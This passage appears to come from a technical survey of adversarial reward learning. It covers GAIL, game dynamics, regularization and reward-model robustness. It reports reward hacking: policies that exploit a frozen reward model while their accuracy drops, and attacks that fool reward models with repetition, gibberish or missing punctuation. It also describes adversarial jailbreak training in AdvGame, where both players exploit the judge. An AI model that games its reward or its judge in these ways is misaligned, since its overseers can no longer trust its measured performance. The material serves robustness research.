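The best-known learned reward player comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It is a discriminator $D_w(s,a)$, a network with weights $w$ that estimates the probability that a state-action pair comes from the agent rather than the expert. The policy has weights $\theta$, and the two players solve

$$\min_\theta\max_w\;\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[\log D_w(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D_w(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi_\theta),$$

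where $\lambda H(\pi_\theta)$ is an entropy bonus that Ho and Ermon set to zero in almost all their experiments. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the current policy.
2. Take one gradient step on $w$, so that the discriminator separates the agent's pairs from the expert's more accurately.
3. Take one step on $\theta$ with $-\log D_w(s,a)$ as the reward. The update rule, trust region policy optimization, limits the KL divergence between the old and the new policy.

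Suppose the agent spends 80 percent of its time driving fast and the expert 50 percent. A fully trained discriminator outputs $0.8/(0.8+0.5)=0.62$ for driving fast and $0.2/(0.2+0.5)=0.29$ for driving carefully. The rewards are 0.49 and 1.25, so the agent drives carefully more often. Once the two occupancy measures match, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and both actions earn 0.69. The final reward network therefore contains no information about how to drive and can't be used to train a new policy from scratch.

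This objective is linear in the occupancy measure, which the policy player chooses to minimize it, and concave in the reward function, which the reward player chooses to maximize it. Without the entropy bonus, the argument about average policies therefore applies, but it does not apply to the weights $\theta$ and $w$. On nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's method nevertheless almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on a humanoid robot, where copying the expert's actions never got above 60 percent. Ho and Ermon also trained the same policy networks against the linear reward classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. On a four-legged robot, both of these versions did worse than random actions.

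### A study of half a million agents

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of tasks and demonstrations. Each configuration's score was its average return during training, which favors fast and stable learning but does not measure worst-case return.

Rescaling the observations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm. It helped in some environments and hurt in others. Results with demonstrations from a trained agent did not carry over reliably to human demonstrations, which required more regularization and worked better with a different reward formula. Most published comparisons use only demonstrations from trained agents.

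The sign of the reward can also help an agent succeed for reasons that have little to do with imitation. The reward $-\log D$ is always positive, so an agent earns more by keeping the episode going. Suppose an episode ends when the robot falls. A robot that the discriminator distinguishes from the expert with 90 percent confidence earns 0.105 per step, or 105 over 1,000 steps. A perfect imitator that falls after 100 steps earns only 69. In tasks where good behavior leads to long episodes, Orsini and colleagues found that $-\log D$ did much better than the alternatives. The advantage disappeared when they let each episode continue in an extra state after a fall, so that falling no longer cut off the agent's reward.

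### Rotation around an equilibrium

In the simplest game that shows rotation, the policy player picks $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the reward player picks $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, their distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ each round. If they take turns, as is usual with networks, and $\eta$ is small, the pair $(x,y)$ stays on an ellipse around the equilibrium and never converges to it. In this case, as with Hedge, only the averages of $x$ and $y$ approach the equilibrium.

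*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in robot training. The adversary changes before the agent's policy has converged, so the agent keeps reacting to it and converges slowly or not at all. COMAL's experiment with circular preferences showed the same rotation in a small game.

The most informative experiment with large networks comes from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026). Its method, AdvGame, trains two language models, an attacker that rewrites prompts and a defender that answers them. The theorem about average policies does not apply, because the game is not zero-sum and the attacker picks prompts rather than rewards. But the training has the same structure, in that two networks learn from each other's latest behavior. To smooth this process, both models learn from text generated by copies of themselves whose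 weights are moving averages of their own.

The table shows the results of changing one part of Paulus and colleagues' method at a time. The three middle columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded on each of three test sets, so lower is better. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness, so higher is better.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
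| Standard method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker not trained to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| Scalar rewards with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |

Removing the averaged weights hurt performance most on two of the three test sets. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own latest output overfits to recent changes. This is consistent with rotation, but noisy updates could have the same effect, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

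Averaging weights can destroy what networks have learned, as the example with swapped hidden units showed. It is safer here because the average covers only recent versions of a single network, whose hidden units still correspond to each other. But because it covers only recent versions, it is not a substitute for the average over all of training that the theorem requires.

### An adversary trained too little

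The theorem requires the reward player to have low regret. If the reward network never changes, its regret per round is the difference between the return during training and the worst-case return. Further training can widen this difference, because the policy gets better at exploiting the fixed reward.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) observed this with a language model that learned mathematics from a frozen reward model. Around step 120, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while accuracy on test problems fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent.

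The remedy is to train the reward model along with the policy. After each batch of answers, a rule-based checker picks a correct one, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong result. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version. The checker accepts only 63 percent of correct answers, but 96 percent of the answers it accepts are correct, so it is a reliable source of good examples. With these updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

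On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 38.5 percent before training, 24.8 percent after training with the frozen reward model and 42.7 percent with Cooper. Using the checker as the reward gave 42.2 percent, so the main benefit of joint training was avoiding the drop in accuracy seen with the frozen reward model. Cooper's reward model is trained to judge answers correctly rather than to lower the policy's score, so it is not a worst-case adversary. This training is possible only because the answers are easy to check.

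An adversary can also be too weak even if it trains a little. The discriminator in the original ORPO code barely distinguished the two policies, so the penalty was almost useless. In AdvGame, training against an attacker that had learned only the required output format left the defender almost as safe on HarmBench but doubled the attack success rate on WildJailbreak.

### An adversary that overwhelms the policy

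In theory, the reward player can be as strong as possible without causing problems, but the policy player also needs low regret. A reward player that is much too strong for the policy player can leave it without a useful learning signal.

In adversarial imitation, this happens when the discriminator separates agent and expert almost perfectly. If it outputs 0.9999 for one action and 0.999 for a better one, the rewards are 0.0001 and 0.001. The better action gets ten times the reward, but noise in the estimated returns can easily hide a difference of 0.0009.

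Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators without internal regularization worked best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. The alternative to such a low rate is to regularize the discriminator. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change between similar inputs, gave the best results overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, were almost as good. On the four easiest tasks, regularization made little difference.

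ORPO's discriminator needed many more updates than this advice suggests, because ORPO uses it to measure how far the policy has moved, and this measurement has to be accurate. In imitation learning, the discriminator is used to find a direction in which the policy can improve, and a less accurate discriminator can work better for this.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method with the same problem, in which an adversary learns to disturb a simulated robot by applying forces to it. Training alternates between updating the robot for several iterations against a fixed adversary and updating the adversary against a fixed robot. Across 50 training runs per task, robots trained this way earned more reward on average than ordinary ones, even without disturbances. Pinto and colleagues warn that a robot can overfit to a fixed adversary,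 that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can prevent the robot from ever achieving its task. Because the forces change the transitions, the robot's return is not linear in the adversary's choices, so the theorem about average policies does not apply.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalize the adversary for driving a walking robot into states where it is about to fall. Training with weaker attacks in these states gave the robot much higher and more consistent returns than training with an adversary that ignored the risk, while stronger attacks there made training collapse. But with the penalty, the robot and the adversary no longer have opposite goals, so the robot never learns to handle the worst disturbances in the states where it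 is most fragile.

### Forgetting earlier opponents

The reward player's regret measures how much worse it does than the best fixed reward over the entire run. To keep regret low, the reward network has to keep penalizing flaws that the policy has already corrected. A network that trains only on the latest policy tends to stop penalizing them, so the policy can return to an old flaw without losing reward. The two players may then repeat the same sequence many times.

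The simplest remedy is a replay buffer, a store of earlier runs. Orsini and colleagues found that the discriminator did best with the largest possible buffer of the agent's past behavior. This may be because a discriminator that samples evenly from all earlier runs separates the expert from the agent's average occupancy measure, which is the quantity in the theorem. The disadvantage is that new flaws carry little weight, since after 1,000 rounds the latest policy makes up only 0.1 percent of the buffer. Long memory also caused the slow convergence of optimistic Hedge, so a buffer that helps the average policy may delay correcting the last one.

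Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use memory in a different way. Their method, Adv-RM, repairs a reward model for language models in rounds:

1. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. It earns the score of the target reward model minus a multiple, around 10, of the score from a second reward model. The target's score must also stay above that of a normal answer.
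2. Keep the attacks on which the two models disagree far more than they do on normal answers.
3. Pair each attack with a good normal answer, and label the attack as the worse of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and all earlier attacks, and train a new reward model from scratch.

After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

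*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits from combining several kinds of attack in adversarial training. Policies trained with the resulting reward models stayed closer to the initial model, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase the judge's preference for the answers, and it made the reward model less accurate on ordinary data.

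### Value estimates that lag behind the reward

Most neural methods train a critic, a network that estimates the return following each action. The policy player's regret bound assumes that every update uses the current policy's returns under the current reward, but the critic learned from earlier rewards.

Suppose the reward for an action changes from 1 to −1, and each update moves the critic's estimate 1 percent of the way toward the new value. The estimate stays positive for 68 updates, and the policy keeps making the action more likely even though its reward is already negative. A slower reward player gives the critic more time to adjust, which may be another reason why low discriminator learning rates work well.

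Bad estimates also add to the early decline of policies copied from the expert. Xu and colleagues traced this decline to a random initial reward. Orsini and colleagues blame the untrained critic as well, and found that in most environments, starting from a copied policy made almost no difference to the overall result.

Learned critics tend to overestimate, so many methods train two and use the lower estimate, but this can introduce a bias in the other direction. If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower one is too low by $0.56\sigma$ on average. Each estimate builds on the estimate for the next step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the error can add up to about $5\sigma$. An adversary makes the critics disagree more, which increases this bias. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large disagreements to their 2026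 method. The earlier UACER instead combines the estimates of a group of critics and becomes more conservative as training proceeds. Both remedies reduce noise, but neither removes the lag, because all the critics can be out of date in the same way.

### A judge that both players exploit

The theorem also assumes that the payoff in training is the payoff the trainer cares about. In AdvGame, a third language model judges the results, and both players learn to get favorable judgments from it.

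This is partly why Paulus and colleagues did not make the game zero-sum. If the attacker earned the negative of the defender's reward, it could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead rewarded the attacker for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one.

The way the judge evaluated answers also mattered. In the standard method, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. When it scored each answer separately, both players' reward curves looked better, but harmful prompts succeeded about three times as often on HarmBench and the defender became less useful. Paulus and colleagues point out that the curves are not comparable because a different judge produced each of them, but a trainer who watched only these curves would have chosen the worse method. Training directly on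 numerical scores with GRPO was also unstable, and the defender's rewards were lower and more erratic, though Paulus and colleagues note that better settings or a better-designed reward might help.

Comparisons between answers seem harder to exploit than scores, but they still fail if the judge overlooks a fault in both answers, because no number of rounds will reveal it. In the reward-selection game, this means the true reward is outside the reward class.

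### When the game has no stable solution

All of these remedies assume that there is a good solution for training to find. With networks, there may be none that small steps can reach, even if the data are perfect. The robot at the two junctions turns left at each with probability $\theta$. If the reward player puts weight $q$ on the reward for two left turns and $1-q$ on the reward for two right turns, the payoff is

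$$f(\theta,q)=q\,\theta^2+(1-q)(1-\theta)^2.$$

This game has no local equilibrium, which is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by a small change. The payoff curves upward in $\theta$, so from any value between 0 and 1, the robot can gain by moving in at least one direction. At $\theta=1$, the reward player puts all its weight on right turns, so the robot gains by occasionally turning right. The robot likewise gains from occasional left turns at $\theta=0$, where the reward player puts all its weight on them.

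Alternating gradient steps of size 0.1 from $\theta=0.51$ and $q=0.5$ circle outward and stop after 43 rounds at $\theta=1$ and $q=0$. The robot then always turns left while the reward counts only right turns, so it earns nothing, although staying at $\theta=0.5$ would have guaranteed it 0.25. Turning right with a small probability $\varepsilon$ would earn only $\varepsilon^2$, so the slope is zero and the policy stops changing, which a trainer who looked only at the weights would mistake for convergence.

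Approximate solutions are hard to find in general. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2020 that approximate local min-max points always exist if the permitted changes are small enough, but that finding one is as hard as computing equilibria in general games, for which no fast algorithm is known. Their proof uses constraints that link the two players' choices. Reward selection has no such constraints, so the proof does not show whether this game is hard to solve. An approximate local solution may also be worthless. The robot's final position is one, because a change of size $\varepsilon$ gains only $\varepsilon^2$.

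### What the remedies can restore

Slower reward updates take little compute, and results from half a million training runs support their use in imitation learning. They keep the learning signal useful and help the critic track the changing reward, but they leave the reward player further from the worst case. Regularizing the reward network has a similar drawback. A network whose output cannot change sharply between similar inputs cannot represent a reward that does, so training does not protect the policy against such rewards. This matters little if the designers believe that the true reward is smooth.

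Saving a population of past opponents comes closest to restoring a guarantee. Suppose the trainer has saved 50 policies and 20 reward networks. Scoring runs of each policy under every reward gives a 50-by-20 matrix, and a linear program then finds the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case return, as in the oracle methods. Apart from sampling error, that worst-case return is known for the 20 rewards and their averages, however badly training went. The trainer has to store the policies and draw one for each run, and the guarantee does not cover rewards that training never produced.

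### Testing a policy with a fresh adversary

The duality gap would show how far a policy is from optimal, but computing it requires exact best responses. A practical substitute is to freeze the policy, train a new reward network from scratch to minimize its return, and measure the return under the resulting reward $\hat r$ on new runs. Since $\hat r$ belongs to the class,

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J(\pi,r)\;\le\;J(\pi,\hat r).$$

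The policy's true worst-case return is therefore at most the measured one. Measuring the other half of the gap requires training a new policy against the frozen reward mixture, and that policy's return is at most that of the true best response. Both errors make the measured gap too small, so the test gives only a lower bound on the true gap. The test uses new runs because a reward network can fit chance features of the runs it trained on, which would make the policy look worse than it is.

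A planner that continues from a stuck policy can give a gap of zero. When the robot is stuck at $\theta=1$, a planner that starts from $\theta=0.5$ moves to $\theta=0$, where it earns 1 and reveals the true gap of 1. Several fresh starts are therefore more informative than one long continuation.

How often attacks on existing reward models succeed depends heavily on the adversary. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with two alternatives, a method that replaces words with synonyms and ordinary training that runs too long. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning the reward model gave a higher score to an answer that human judges considered worse.

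| Reward model | Synonyms | Overlong training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13 | 24 | 83 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18 | 18 | 79 |

A trainer who had only the two weaker attacks would have thought these models were fairly robust. Adv-RM found that the first model rewarded answers that repeat the prompt, the second did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to answers without punctuation. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 percent of the Adv-RM attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent of the same attacks, probably because the attacks fooled these judges as well.

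Adv-RM searches for disagreement between its two reward models, so it can also miss errors that they share. Its attacks stopped working after two rounds, which shows that the repaired model resists this kind of attack, but the model may still have other exploitable errors.

Searching for the policy on which two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ disagree most is ordinary reinforcement learning with $r-r'$ as the reward, because the difference between their returns is $\langle\mu,r-r'\rangle$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves a similar result for errors in a learned simulator, where the adversary is a policy that looks for places where the simulator is wrong. Training the simulator against this adversary reduced its prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most for control.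 But the search still has the weaknesses of reinforcement learning, so it may miss a policy that exploits the simulator.

Restricting the reward class can make half of the test exact. If the reward player can only choose from a list, or only change the last layer of a frozen network within convex limits, the trainer can compute the worst reward for the frozen policy without training an adversary. This gives the policy's worst-case return over that class, up to sampling error. Checking whether a better policy exists still requires a search that can fail.
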